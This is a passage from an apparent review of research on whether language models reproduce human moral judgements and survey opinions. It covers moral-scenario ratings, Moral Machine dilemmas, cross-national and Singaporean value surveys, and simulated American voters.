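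The researchers also chose the changes to expose a weakness, so the drop in correlation doesn't estimate how well models do on new scenarios in general. They cite a mathematical proof that nobody can feasibly learn, from observations alone, a model that responds as people do to every possible input. This means any model learned that way will fail on some inputs, but the proof doesn't show whether it will fail often enough to matter.

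Another difficulty is that some items were odd. Participants had to rate people who "rescued a tree from an injured kitten" or closed an elevator door on "an elderly mosquito". Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, object that nobody has a settled moral view of such events. Three of the eight researchers had also worked on the 2023 article, so they were defending their own result, though with new data and stronger models. They rewrote 72 of the original scenarios to vary the help or harm caused, the victim's vulnerability and the person's intentions, and had 727 Americans rate both versions.

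Their four models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5 and Alibaba's open model Qwen-3-32B. Correlations with the human averages were 0.97 to 0.98 on the old scenarios and 0.89 to 0.95 on the new ones. The average error was 0.08 points larger on the new scenarios, which could be due to chance. GPT-5 had the highest overall correlation, at 0.97, but Qwen's ratings were closer to the human ones, with a mean squared error of 0.57 compared with 1.00 for GPT-5. These results are good evidence that the original finding did not depend on memorised sentences.

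On the 30 pairs written by Schröder and colleagues, the models again did worse after the rewording, by an average of 1.08 points. The 2026 team then tried to work out how much of this gap came from the strangeness of the sentences rather than from the models. People had rated the reworded items as more confusing than any other group of scenarios and had disagreed more about them. Adjusting for confusion reduced the gap to 0.63 points. Adjusting for disagreement as well reduced it to 0.44, which was no longer statistically significant.

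That result is weaker than it sounds. The 95% confidence interval for the remaining gap runs from −0.21 to 1.08, so the data are compatible with no gap and with one as large as before. Allowing for disagreement among people can also remove real model errors from the gap. In one pair, a campaign to release "wrongfully convicted" prisoners becomes a campaign to release "rightfully convicted" ones. The new sentence is clear, and people's average rating fell from 2.60 to −1.35, but they disagreed about it more than about any other item. GPT-4o-mini rated it 3.81, almost the same as its rating of the original. Dillion and colleagues acknowledge that disagreement can reflect a contested question as well as noise in the human average.

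Several other sentences that GPT-4o-mini misjudged are equally easy to understand. It gave 3.81 to someone who pays off debts before buying food for their children, while people gave −0.32. It gave 3.74 to someone who finds an expensive briefcase and looks for its key, while people gave −0.47. So unclear sentences don't explain all of its errors.

The rewritten scenarios of 2026 also test something slightly different from those of Schröder and colleagues, who looked for the smallest change in text that would change the meaning. The 2026 scenarios vary features known to influence moral judgement, the kind that, according to the 2023 article, models should detect easily. A model could handle these changes well and still miss a single decisive word. The figure of 1.08 points is an average over four models. One is GPT-5, from August 2025, the strongest model in this exchange, but Schröder and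 colleagues had already tested two of the other three. The average therefore doesn't show whether stronger models still make GPT-4o-mini's mistakes.

### The same answer on a thousand runs

Psychologists rarely want only an average, because experiments compare groups of people whose answers vary. Simulating an experiment therefore takes many answers from a model. In *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023) used GPT-3.5 to simulate studies from Many Labs 2, a large project that repeated 28 psychology studies on new participants. They left out half of the studies, mostly because these needed pictures, handwriting or comparisons between countries, and ran each of the other 14 about 1,000 times.

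The runs differed only through the randomness with which a language model picks its next word. A setting called temperature controls this. If the model gives each possible answer i a score zᵢ, it chooses that answer with probability

p(i) = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σ e^(zⱼ/T)

where T is the temperature. The researchers used the default value of 1. With two options whose scores differ by 5, the model then picks the higher-scoring option about 99.3% of the time, since e⁵ is about 148.

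In six of the 14 studies, GPT-3.5 gave the same answer on all or nearly all runs, so the researchers could not run the planned statistical tests. They called this the "correct answer" effect, because the model treated questions of opinion as if they had one right answer. The six included two well-known moral experiments. In one, participants judge whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one person to save five, either by diverting a runaway trolley or by pushing a man in front of it. In the other, by the philosopher Joshua Knobe, they judge whether a company executive intentionally caused a side effect of a decision, and people say yes more readily when the side effect is harmful than when it is helpful.

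Uniform answers can still match the majority's view, so the effect doesn't contradict the high correlations for average ratings. But the answers weren't always stable. In a study of political differences in morality, GPT-3.5 described itself as conservative in 99.6% of runs, but as liberal in 99.3% when the researchers reversed the order of the answer choices. Most of the other "correct answers" stayed the same when the order changed, and in one follow-up study the answer also stayed the same when the demographic details in the prompt changed.

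Of the eight studies that the researchers could analyse, GPT-3.5 reproduced the original findings of three, or 37.5%. Many Labs 2, which used human participants, reproduced four. A difference of one study means little, but GPT-3.5's effect sizes were often far from the human ones. Psychologists measure effect size with Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers vary. In one study, people judge an expensive scarf to be a more generous gift than a cheap coat, even though the coat costs slightly more. The effect was 0.78 in Many Labs 2 and 9.25 in GPT-3.5. The low variation in GPT-3.5's answers probably explains part of this gap, since a smaller standard deviation gives a larger d. In another study, on tempting fate, the human effect was 0.18 and GPT-3.5's was −2.49, in the opposite direction.

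Asking the same question many times may be a poor way to find out what a model can predict about disagreement. In their 2026 tests on 144 moral scenarios, Dillion and colleagues compared 500 repeated answers with direct requests for estimates, such as the share of people who would choose each rating or the standard deviation of the ratings. Repeated answers were consistently among the worst methods. GPT-5's estimates of the standard deviation had a correlation of 0.53 with the real values, so they partly tracked which acts divide people. The best way of asking differed between models. Qwen did poorly when asked for shares, often returning no usable answer, but did better when asked for an average and a standard deviation.

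### High scores in small models

By 2026, closely matching average moral ratings no longer required a large commercial model. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) found correlations of 0.91 for Gemma 2 9B, 0.97 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.98 for Gemma 3 27B, all open models small enough to run on modest equipment. The 68 test sentences described only 17 acts, each in four versions with more or fewer grammatical errors. The acts ranged from very immoral to very moral, so a model could score well by telling good from bad, as with the 30 scenarios above. On the 464 older scenarios, Qwen2.5 7B reached 0.92.

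Cho and colleagues tested whether models keep moral goodness apart from other kinds by asking people and models to rate the grammar of the same sentences. People's ratings of grammar and morality were almost unrelated, but many of the models gave lower grammar ratings to grammatical sentences about immoral acts. On a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen2.5 7B gave a grammar rating of −3.77 to a correct sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop, and 9.29 to one about paying for clean water with retirement savings. Its estimates of objects' prices also followed the morality of the act in the sentence.

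The researchers then altered the model's internal activity along a direction associated with morality. This moved its grammar ratings closer to people's, which suggests that moral content had been interfering with them. The large commercial models' ratings showed no such interference. The smaller models had near-perfect moral scores, but a broad distinction between good and bad also affected their non-moral judgements.

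### The same verdict with different motives

Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, tested whether models that agree with people's moral judgements of an act also agree with them about the motives behind it. They used a published study in which a physician learns that a colleague has billed a health insurer for treatment that never took place. The physician either keeps silent or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Two groups, of 125 and 742 people, had rated the physician's motives and moral character on scales from 1 to 6.

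Wu and Dreher gave the scenario to five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, using personas that matched each human group in age, gender and share of students. With the smaller group's version of the story, the models' average character ratings in the four situations correlated with people's at 0.90 to 0.95. But a correlation over four averages is weak evidence. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.92 even though it rated silence and going to the newspaper almost the same, at 4.09 and 4.08.

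The motives separated people from models more clearly. The table shows how average ratings changed between silence and any kind of report.

| Rating of the physician | People | Range over five models |
|---|---|---|
| Good moral character | +1.23 | +0.62 to +2.61 |
| Acting from duty | +2.55 | +0.62 to +4.95 |
| Wanting to help others | −0.01 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
| Wanting to harm the colleague | +0.66 | −0.38 to +0.49 |

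People thought better of a physician who reported the fraud and saw more duty in the decision. They also suspected more hostility towards the colleague, but didn't see a greater wish to help. All five models rated the wish to help higher, and their ratings of hostility changed little or inconsistently. People who saw more hostility rated the physician's character lower. This link was significantly weaker in four of the five models.

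Wu and Dreher note that rescaling the models' ratings to fit the human averages would leave most of these differences in place, so the problem is separate from the exaggerated ratings in Grizzard's test. A model that rates whistleblowers as kinder than people do might well misjudge a new story in which the physician has a grudge, though the study did not test this. The study also used only one scenario, and the researchers did not register their analyses in advance. Many of the models' ratings were at the top of the scale, which can distort estimates of how two ratings are related. The difference between models and people in rating the wish to help is the firmest result, because it appears in every model and doesn't depend on those estimates.

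### Whether a model can replace participants

Harding, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2023), in *AI language models cannot replace human research participants*, agree that the correlation of 0.95 is impressive but deny that it supports replacing human participants. Their main argument is about scenarios that no human participant has rated. If a model gives a surprising answer to one of these, people might answer the same way. But the model might also have reacted to an irrelevant detail of the prompt, or the scenario might be too unlike its training text. A psychologist can't tell which from the answer alone, so she has to ask people.

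The 2023 article proposed modest uses for language models: refining hypotheses, trying out questions and providing a further check on human data. Harding and colleagues replied that refining hypotheses never involved participants and that checking human data still requires someone to collect it. They also doubted that models could try out questions properly, because a program that processes text so well would not have trouble where people do. The 2026 tests count against that doubt, since GPT-5's predictions of how confusing people would find each scenario correlated at 0.81 with people's own ratings.

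Dillion and colleagues had also suggested in 2023 that data from a model should shift a researcher's beliefs only slightly. Harding and colleagues agree, so the two sides are closer on this point than their titles suggest. Harding and colleagues give the example of a model that classes controlled forest burns as morally good. This offers a little reassurance that some people would too, but many sources offer as much reassurance without counting as experimental data.

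The argument about new cases doesn't show that every answer needs checking. Scientists routinely trust an instrument on things they haven't measured another way, once it has worked on enough similar ones. The 72 rewritten scenarios provide this kind of track record, so someone with a similar scenario has reason to expect a similar error. But it is hard to know which scenarios are similar enough. Swapping "wrongfully" for "rightfully" changes only one word, yet it led GPT-4o-mini to an answer more than five points from the human average on a scale of eight.

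In 2026, Dillion and colleagues tested whether models can signal which of their answers are unreliable by asking them how confident they were in their ratings. GPT-5's confidence was practically uncorrelated with its error in predicting the average (−0.02), and GPT-4o-mini was more confident where its errors were larger. GPT-5's confidence gave some indication of how well it had predicted the spread of people's answers. For averages, though, researchers still need a human sample to find out how large the errors are for a new kind of scenario. Schröder and colleagues recommend such a check for every new application. The sample can be smaller than a full study if it is meant to estimate the model's error, and some researchers combine it statistically with the model's predictions.

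Harding and colleagues add that even a much more accurate model would go out of date, because it learns from text written up to a certain time while moral opinion keeps changing. Opinion can change quickly, as American attitudes to gay and transgender people did in the 2000s. Training a new model on more recent text weakens the objection for slow changes, but after a rapid change, people may hold a new view for some time before much of the training text reflects it.

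## Moral judgements and opinions across countries

Moral opinions differ between places as well as over time, but most of the human judgements in the tests of Delphi and GPT-3.5 came from Americans. The Moral Machine website collected judgements from much more of the world. It showed visitors a self-driving car with failed brakes and asked whom the car should spare. Edmond Awad and colleagues, who ran the site, report in *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018) that it gathered 40 million decisions in ten languages from about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

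### From choices to preferences

Each dilemma had two outcomes. In one dilemma, for example, the car either drives on and kills three elderly pedestrians crossing on a red light, or swerves into a barrier and kills the man, woman and boy inside. The site randomly varied how many characters were in danger, whether they were human, their age, sex, fitness and social status, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, whether they were obeying the law, and whether the car had to swerve to save them.

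Random variation lets researchers isolate one detail by averaging over the others. They calculate a preference score, known technically as the average marginal component effect. For age, it is

score = P(spared | young) − P(spared | old)

*Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) reports a worldwide score of 0.49 for the preference for sparing the young over the old. A score of 0 means that age made no difference, 1 means that people always spared the young, and a negative score means that they favoured the old. Participants who had to choose between young and old people therefore spared the young about 74.5% of the time and the old about 25.5%.

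The site received at least 100 responses from each of 130 countries. According to MIT News, the researchers found no marked differences in moral preferences by age, education, gender, income, politics or religion, but found larger differences between groups of countries. A summary by the security company Sophos (2018) describes a Western group that includes North America and many European countries, an Eastern group that includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and a Southern group made up largely of Latin American countries. People in the Southern group had a stronger preference for sparing the young. In all 130 countries, participants tended to spare the larger group of people. This preference was weakest in Japan, with a score of 0.374, which means participants there chose the larger group about 69% of the time.

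### The same dilemmas for language models

Takemoto (2023), in *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, turned the pictures into written descriptions and generated 50,000 dilemmas. He asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2 which outcome was "better for autonomous driving", but gave GPT-4 only 10,000 of the dilemmas because of the cost. He was therefore asking for each model's own verdict rather than a prediction of people's choices.

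Most of the models preferred to save humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, as people do. PaLM 2 slightly preferred to save the smaller group. When Takemoto asked why, its explanation was often that fewer people would die, which was false in those cases. Llama 2 gave no clear choice in about 20% of the dilemmas, and a larger version of it almost never chose, so he left that version out of the comparison.

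*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024) extended the test to 52 models. The table gives its approximate scores for people and for two families of OpenAI models. A positive score favours the first group in each row.

| Preference | People | GPT-4 | Most GPT-4o models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.6 | above 0.9 | 0.9 |
| More people over fewer | 0.6–0.7 | above 0.9 | 0.7 |
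| Law-abiding over law-breaking | 0.3–0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.1 | 0.5 | above 0.5 |
| Women over men | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Fit over less fit | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

GPT-4's answers usually favoured the same side as people's, but more strongly. Takemoto suggests that training may reward confident answers, or that models overemphasise values common in Western text, but he did not test either idea.

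Part of the exaggeration comes from comparing one model with many people. A human score of 0.6 for saving more people means about 80% of choices favoured the larger group. A model that always saved the larger group would score 1.0. It could agree with most people in nearly every such dilemma and still score 0.4 higher than people did, because the human score also includes the minority's choices. GPT-3.5's uniform answers caused the same problem in simulations of psychology experiments. However, this difference between one model and many people can't explain the reversed preference on fitness, or why the GPT-4o models favoured the young much less than people did (0.2 against 0.5).

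Newer versions of a model did not reliably match people's judgements more closely. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet moved closer to the human scores between versions 3 and 3.5, while Claude Haiku moved further away. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash went from strongly favouring passengers (−0.7) to strongly favouring pedestrians (0.7) in a single update, although people are nearly indifferent. A researcher who validates one version therefore can't assume the next will behave the same way.

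Letting models discuss their choices didn't help either. In *The Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Todorov, Müller and colleagues had five models vote on 1,000 dilemmas and then debate those on which they disagreed. The models agreed unanimously on 94.7% of the dilemmas, but the average gap between their scores and people's rose from 0.209 to 0.315. Todorov and colleagues attribute this to the debate pushing the models towards simple rules such as always saving humans. But much of the increase probably comes from the loss of variety between models. A group decision replaces five votes with one, which removes any remaining disagreement even without persuasion, and for four of the five models, the individual gap with people changed by less than 0.07 in either direction.

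### Larger models and the human average

Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, asked whether size brings models closer to people. He tested 75 configurations, which included different versions of the same model and the same version with and without extended reasoning. They ranged from 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters. For each one he combined the nine preference scores into a single distance from the human scores:

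D = √Σ(mᵢ − hᵢ)²

Here mᵢ is the model's score on preference i and hᵢ is the human score. A model that is off by 0.2 on all nine preferences has a distance of √(9 × 0.04), or 0.6. A model that is off by 0.6 on one preference and right on the others has the same distance, so the distance alone doesn't show how a model's error is spread across the preferences.

The distance fell as size increased, roughly according to a power law:

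D ∝ S^(−0.10)

S is the number of parameters. A model ten times larger has an expected distance about 21% smaller (10^(−0.10) ≈ 0.794). Halving the distance takes a model about 1,000 times larger (2^(1/0.10) = 1,024).

Model size accounted for half of the variation in the logarithm of the distance (R² = 0.50), so two models of the same size can differ considerably. Models that reason at length before answering were closer to people. The fitted coefficients imply that their distance was about 30% smaller at 1 billion parameters but only about 9% smaller at 100 billion. Release date made no detectable difference once Takemoto allowed for size and model family, but 95% of the models came from 2024 and 2025, so the test could easily have missed slow improvement.

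These results don't establish that size itself causes the change. Larger models usually also have bigger budgets and better training, and the sizes of the commercial models are estimates by outsiders. Takemoto also left out most base models because they often answer such prompts unreliably, so the study provides little evidence of how much of the resemblance comes from later training.

A more basic difficulty is that the human target is a single set of nine averages. Takemoto notes that most of the data comes from participants in Western countries. They were also volunteers who found a website, not a representative sample of any population. If a larger model's score for saving more people rose from 0.4 to 0.6, it would reach the worldwide average but move away from Japan's 0.374. This would count as progress in the scaling result, although the model would represent Japanese participants less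 well.

*Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025) calculates separate Eastern and Western scores as weighted averages of the countries in each region. Repeating the scaling analysis with regional scores like these as targets would show whether larger models' judgements get closer to those of people in general or mainly to those of the people who supplied most of the data.

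### Attitude surveys

Surveys with planned samples give a better picture of national opinion than a website for volunteers. Two studies from 2023 used such surveys to examine whose views language models resemble. *Which Humans?*, by Atari and colleagues, compared GPT models with people in many countries and found that the models resembled people less in countries that were culturally more distant from the United States. Durmus and colleagues built GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of questions from international surveys. When they named a country in the prompt, the model's answers moved closer to those of people in that country, but sometimes expressed stereotypes. Translating the questions into another language did not necessarily make the answers most similar to those of that language's speakers.

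*Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2025) compared about 20 models with two surveys of moral attitudes. In the World Values Survey, people in 55 countries said how justifiable they found 19 acts, such as divorce and tax evasion. In a 2013 Pew survey, people in 39 countries said whether eight kinds of behaviour were morally acceptable.

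For open models, the researchers compared the probability of statements such as "In [country], divorce is always justifiable" with that of the same statements using "never justifiable". They did the same with four other pairs of words and averaged the results. OpenAI's chat models did not provide the necessary probabilities, so the researchers asked them for a rating from −1 to 1. Scores from the two methods may not be comparable. The table shows the correlation between each model's scores and national averages across all country-topic pairs.

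| Model | World Values Survey | Pew |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| Gemma, 9 billion parameters | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 0.04 | −0.04 |
| Qwen, 72 billion | −0.08 | −0.06 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | −0.33 | −0.60 |

Larger models did not always match opinion better, and Gemma did far better than models eight times its size. Colour maps of the results by country show that no model did well everywhere. The match did not decline steadily with distance from the United States. For example, a version of Falcon, an open model with 40 billion parameters, matched opinion well in parts of the Middle East.

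Even the best correlations are weak evidence that a model can predict how countries differ. People nearly everywhere consider theft harder to justify than divorce. A model that reproduced only this general ranking of topics, with the same answers for every country, would still achieve a positive correlation over all country-topic pairs. Its correlations within each country could also be high, because they compare topics with one another. To test whether a model predicts national differences, researchers need to correlate predicted and real opinion across countries, one topic at a time.

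The researchers also say they set responses such as "don't know" to 0 before averaging, although the survey's scale runs from 1 to 10. If 10% of people in a country don't answer and the others average 5, the country's average becomes 4.5. Countries where more people decline to answer would then appear stricter than they are.

The accuracy of predictions for individuals also varies by region. *SocioBench* (2025) reports that models matched 30% to 40% of individual respondents' answers to social surveys, and generally did worse for Africans than for people from Europe, North America and Oceania. This agrees with the older finding of a Western skew, even though these models had been told whom to imitate. Part of the gap may arise because Africans' answers are harder to predict from the personal details in the prompt, whatever the method. Fitting a conventional statistical model to the same details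 would show how large that part is.

*SimBench* (2025) found that models lost the most accuracy when asked to simulate groups defined by how religious they are. The paper treats this loss as an upper bound because its questions were chosen to show strong differences between groups. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) summarises tests from Chile and Lithuania. In Chile, accuracy varied widely between questions. In Lithuanian surveys of organisations, averages were plausible, but relationships between answers were distorted and the tendency to agree with statements changed.

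### Singapore

Singapore has large Chinese, Malay and Indian populations and several major religions, so researchers can examine such differences within one country. In *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) used answers from 2,012 people there to 214 World Values Survey questions. They told each model to answer as a typical member of a group, such as Chinese Buddhists, and counted a prediction as correct if it matched the group's most common answer.

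GPT-4.1 was right 57.4% of the time on 48 groups defined by two traits, while seven small open models averaged 45.0%. The next table shows the open models' accuracy by age and ethnicity. The researchers left out groups with fewer than 30 respondents.

| Age | Chinese | Indian | Malay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16–24 | 48.9% | – | – |
| 25–34 | 48.5% | 43.3% | 41.2% |
| 35–44 | 44.8% | 40.7% | 38.1% |
| 45–54 | 43.1% | 43.4% | 42.5% |
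| 55–64 | 45.0% | – | 39.7% |
| 65 and over | 44.8% | – | – |

The models predicted young Chinese people best and Malays aged 35 to 44 worst. Tan and colleagues conclude that models favour young, male, Chinese and Christian personas, but the advantage for Chinese people almost disappears among those aged 45 to 54. It also varies by religion. Accuracy was 49.4% for Chinese Protestants and 48.6% for Chinese people without a religion, but only 44.4% for Chinese Buddhists, about the same as for Malay Muslims (44.0%) and Indian Hindus (44.3%).

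Small samples may account for some of the gap. The survey included only 41 Malays and 271 Chinese people aged 35 to 44. With as few as 41 respondents, chance can change which answer is most common, and a model then loses points for missing an answer that may not be typical of the group. The researchers found no relationship between a group's size and the margin of its leading answer. That is only partly reassuring, because the same margin is less reliable among 41 people than among 271.

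### What local training data changed

Tan and colleagues then fine-tuned the open models on the most common answers of 50 other groups, including single categories such as Malays and combinations such as Chinese women. Average accuracy on the 48 test groups rose by 17.4 percentage points. Sailor2, a model designed for South-East Asian languages, improved from 35.6% to 72.0% and overtook GPT-4.1.

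The researchers take this as evidence that models can combine what they learn about separate traits. But there may be a simpler explanation, because the training and test sets contained the same 214 questions. On 49 of these, every group had the same most common answer, and on many others most groups agreed. A model could therefore improve a lot by learning the usual Singaporean answer to each question, without learning anything about how Malay or Hindu opinion differs. Comparing the models with a rule that gives every group the national majority's answer would help separate the two explanations.

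Whether fine-tuning made predictions more equal across groups depends on the measure. It reduced the relative gap in accuracy between the best and worst predicted groups, but increased the relative gap in the size of errors. For example, the average error, measured as a share of each question's scale, fell from 0.313 to 0.215 for Malays aged 55 to 64 and from 0.239 to 0.145 for Chinese people aged 25 to 34. The absolute gap between the two groups hardly changed, from 0.074 to 0.070, but the Malay group's error went from 31% larger than the Chinese group's to 48% larger. Since errors fell for both groups, the wider relative gap is a reason to report results for each group separately, not to avoid local data.

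### Closer averages, missing disagreement

In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, Lam, Voo and Ma (2026) simulated the same 2,012 Singaporeans with GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026. They gave it 14 details about each person, including age, religion, job and language spoken at home, and created 30 simulated respondents per person. The questions covered eight effects of immigration and how justifiable 19 acts are. Asking them in small blocks rather than all at once made little difference to accuracy.

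The simulated averages differed from the real ones by about 0.4 standard deviations. Errors were larger on immigration than on moral questions, which used a scale from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable).

| Act | Real average | Simulated, small blocks | Simulated, all at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divorce | 4.14 | 6.02 | 6.24 |
| Homosexuality | 3.38 | 5.05 | 4.20 |
| Death penalty | 4.70 | 5.39 | 5.33 |
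| Suicide | 2.42 | 1.77 | 1.42 |
| Benefits fraud | 2.51 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

GPT-5.4 overestimated how accepting Singaporeans are of divorce and homosexuality, and how strictly they judge fraud. It also overstated their belief that immigration strengthens cultural diversity. Several of these errors are consistent with a lean towards Western liberal opinion, but the study did not compare the simulated answers with those of Western respondents. The error on fraud resembles those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which exaggerated people's judgements of bad acts when tested.

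The simulation was much worse at reproducing disagreement. On average, the standard deviation of its answers was less than a quarter of the real one, and on seven moral questions all 60,360 simulated respondents answered 1. The main exception was the question on homosexuality, where the answers had about two-thirds of the real spread. Lam and colleagues suggest that the model represents this issue as contested in Singapore.

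About 40% of the simulated answers matched those of the corresponding person. Some of these matches required no information about that person, because the model predicted that everyone would condemn acts such as theft and terrorism. So even with a much newer model and a detailed persona, the simulation was a poor substitute for a survey of Singaporeans, particularly for finding out who disagrees with whom.

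### Possible causes of the skew

The usual explanation is that training text contains more writing from some societies than from others. This is plausible, but hard to test directly because most developers don't disclose their training data. Models built for South-East Asia offer an indirect test, and their results are mixed. Before fine-tuning, SEA-LION was the best of the seven open models in Singapore, with 53.0%, but Sailor2 was the worst. Regional text may help, but a model built for a region doesn't always predict its answers better. Fine-tuning on local answers improved the predictions, but it is unclear whether the models learned about Singaporean opinion or just the survey's format.

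A second explanation for the skew is the dominance of English in training. The translation test by Durmus and colleagues is evidence that asking in the local language does not remove the skew. Mohammadi and colleagues cite a 2023 study of multilingual models in 13 languages, in which the models often failed to match the values of the people who speak those languages. A direct test would compare models that differ only in the share of English in their training. These studies instead changed the language of the question or used models trained on several languages.

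Feedback training, in which people rate a model's answers and developers adjust it to produce answers that raters prefer, could also shift its opinions towards those of the raters or the company. To measure this, researchers would need to compare models before and after feedback training, country by country. The Moral Machine studies do not isolate the effect of this training. In Singapore, a few models refused up to 6.66% of the questions, on subjects such as homosexuality and domestic violence, and fine-tuning on survey answers removed most of these refusals. This is limited evidence about safety training more broadly. Refusals reduce the number of answers a model can predict, but they don't show whether feedback training changed the answers it does give.

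Some of the apparent skew may come from the surveys. A translated question can have a slightly different meaning, and people in some cultures may avoid the ends of a scale. So a model could predict a country's actual views perfectly and still miss its recorded averages. None of the studies above tested this, for instance by giving bilingual people the same questions in both languages. But translation can't easily explain the gaps between age groups within Singapore's Chinese population.

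Personas can also distort a model's answers. The Korean study cites a benchmark on American and international surveys in which models overestimated how well demographic traits predict people's attitudes. Naming a country or religion may therefore replace a model's default opinion with a stereotype. This explanation has more direct support than some of the others, because researchers can compare how strongly a trait predicts real answers with how strongly it affects simulated ones.

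## Simulated American survey respondents

Long-running surveys publish anonymous records of what thousands of Americans have said about themselves and their opinions. Researchers can use these records to build detailed personas based on real people, then check the simulated answers against the recorded ones. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) introduced this method, called silicon sampling. The study used GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter OpenAI model that preceded GPT-3.5.

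Argyle and colleagues argued that GPT-3 has many biases, rather than the single overall bias critics often describe, because its training text contains the views of many different groups. Prompts about a conservative churchgoer and a young liberal should therefore produce different attitudes. If these match the attitudes of the real groups, the biases are useful to social scientists.

### From a survey record to a simulated voter

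The main source was the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running survey of American voters. A program put facts from each respondent's record into a template of short first-person sentences, such as "Politically, I am a strong Republican. Racially, I am white. I am male." The voting test used up to ten facts: race, gender, age, ideology, party, interest in politics, church attendance, whether the person discussed politics, feelings about the American flag, and state of residence.

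Each of these backstories ended with an unfinished sentence such as "In 2016, I voted for". GPT-3 assigns a probability to every possible next word. The researchers added up the probabilities of words that indicated a vote for Donald Trump, including "Trump", "Donald" and "Republican", and did the same for Hillary Clinton. They then rescaled the two totals to add up to 1. If the Trump words had a total probability of 0.30 and the Clinton words 0.20, the simulated respondent would have a 60% chance of voting for Trump (0.30/0.50).

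Taking the backstories from a survey also helps with another problem, which is that the people who write online are not typical of all voters. The predicted Republican share of the vote is

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B)

where B is a type of backstory, P(B) is the share of people who have it, and P(V | B) is the probability that such a person votes Republican. Suppose half of all voters are under 50, and the model correctly predicts that 40% of them and 60% of older people vote Republican. If 80% of the training text comes from younger people, a prompt without a backstory might lead to an estimate of 44%. With equal numbers of younger and older backstories, the estimate is the correct 50%.

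This correction works only if the model is right about how each group votes. Argyle and colleagues call the property it needs algorithmic fidelity, meaning that the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social background in the model mirror those in real groups. They set four conditions:

- People cannot distinguish the model's answers from human ones.
- People who read the answers can infer the main features of the backstory.
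- The answers follow naturally from the backstory in form, tone and content.
- The answers show the same relationships between ideas, demographic traits and behaviour as human data.

They give no numerical thresholds and instead ask for repeated evidence from different data sets, measures and groups. This makes the idea flexible but also makes it hard to say when a model has failed.

### What GPT-3 got right

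In their first study, Argyle and colleagues used an earlier survey in which people had listed four words to describe Republicans and four to describe Democrats. They gave GPT-3 the backstories of 2,107 participants and had it write lists too. Then 2,873 other people rated the lists without knowing who or what had written them. These raters thought a person had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They guessed the participant's political leaning correctly for 60.1% of the human lists and 52.8% of GPT-3's. Random guessing would have been right a third of the time.

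The second study compared simulated and reported votes in three presidential elections. To match votes person by person, the researchers counted any probability above 50% as a Republican vote.

| Election | Republican share, ANES | Republican share, GPT-3 | Individual votes matched | Matched among independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 40.4% | 39.1% | 85% | 59% |
| 2016 | 47.7% | 43.2% | 87% | 62% |
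| 2020 | 41.2% | 47.2% | 89% | 53% |

GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, so it could not have memorised the 2020 result. It matched individual respondents' votes most often that year, but its estimate of the overall vote share was also the furthest off. The error was six percentage points, which would be enough to get the winner wrong in a close election.

The backstories also made most votes easy to predict, because they usually included the person's party and ideology. GPT-3 matched 97% of strong partisans' votes, but did little better than chance for independents in 2020. Argyle and colleagues tested shorter backstories on the 2016 vote and found that party was more informative than ideology, though no single detail accounted for all the accuracy. Their comparisons between backstories and between language models don't show how much GPT-3 improved on assuming that everyone votes for their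 own party.

High agreement can also reflect how one-sided a group's votes are. GPT-3 matched 97% of Black respondents' votes in 2012, but Cohen's kappa, which adjusts agreement for chance, was only 0.31:

κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement, calculated from these two figures, was about 96%. Nearly all Black respondents voted for Barack Obama, so a program could match almost all of their votes using only the race given in the backstory.

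In the third study, the researchers gave GPT-3 a respondent's real answers to eleven questions in the form of an interview and asked it to answer a twelfth. They then measured the association between answers to each pair of questions with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). On average, the associations involving GPT-3's answers were 0.026 lower than the human ones. That is close, but errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. Filling one gap in a real questionnaire is also easier than inventing a whole respondent whose answers fit together.

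Argyle and colleagues did not score individual matches in this third study, because they expected the simulation to reproduce groups rather than particular people. They proposed that researchers use silicon samples to try out question wordings and choose which relationships to study before paying for human participants. Their word-list study cost $29 to run on GPT-3.

### Whose opinions a model gives by default

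Chatbot users rarely provide a backstory, so in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) tested whose views models give without one. They built OpinionQA from 1,498 multiple-choice questions in Pew surveys on subjects such as guns, privacy and personal relationships. For nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, they compared the probability the model gave each answer letter with the share of the American public, and of each of 60 demographic groups, who chose that answer.

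Their representativeness score is based on Wasserstein distance, the average number of steps that answers must move along the scale:

score = 1 − W / (N − 1)

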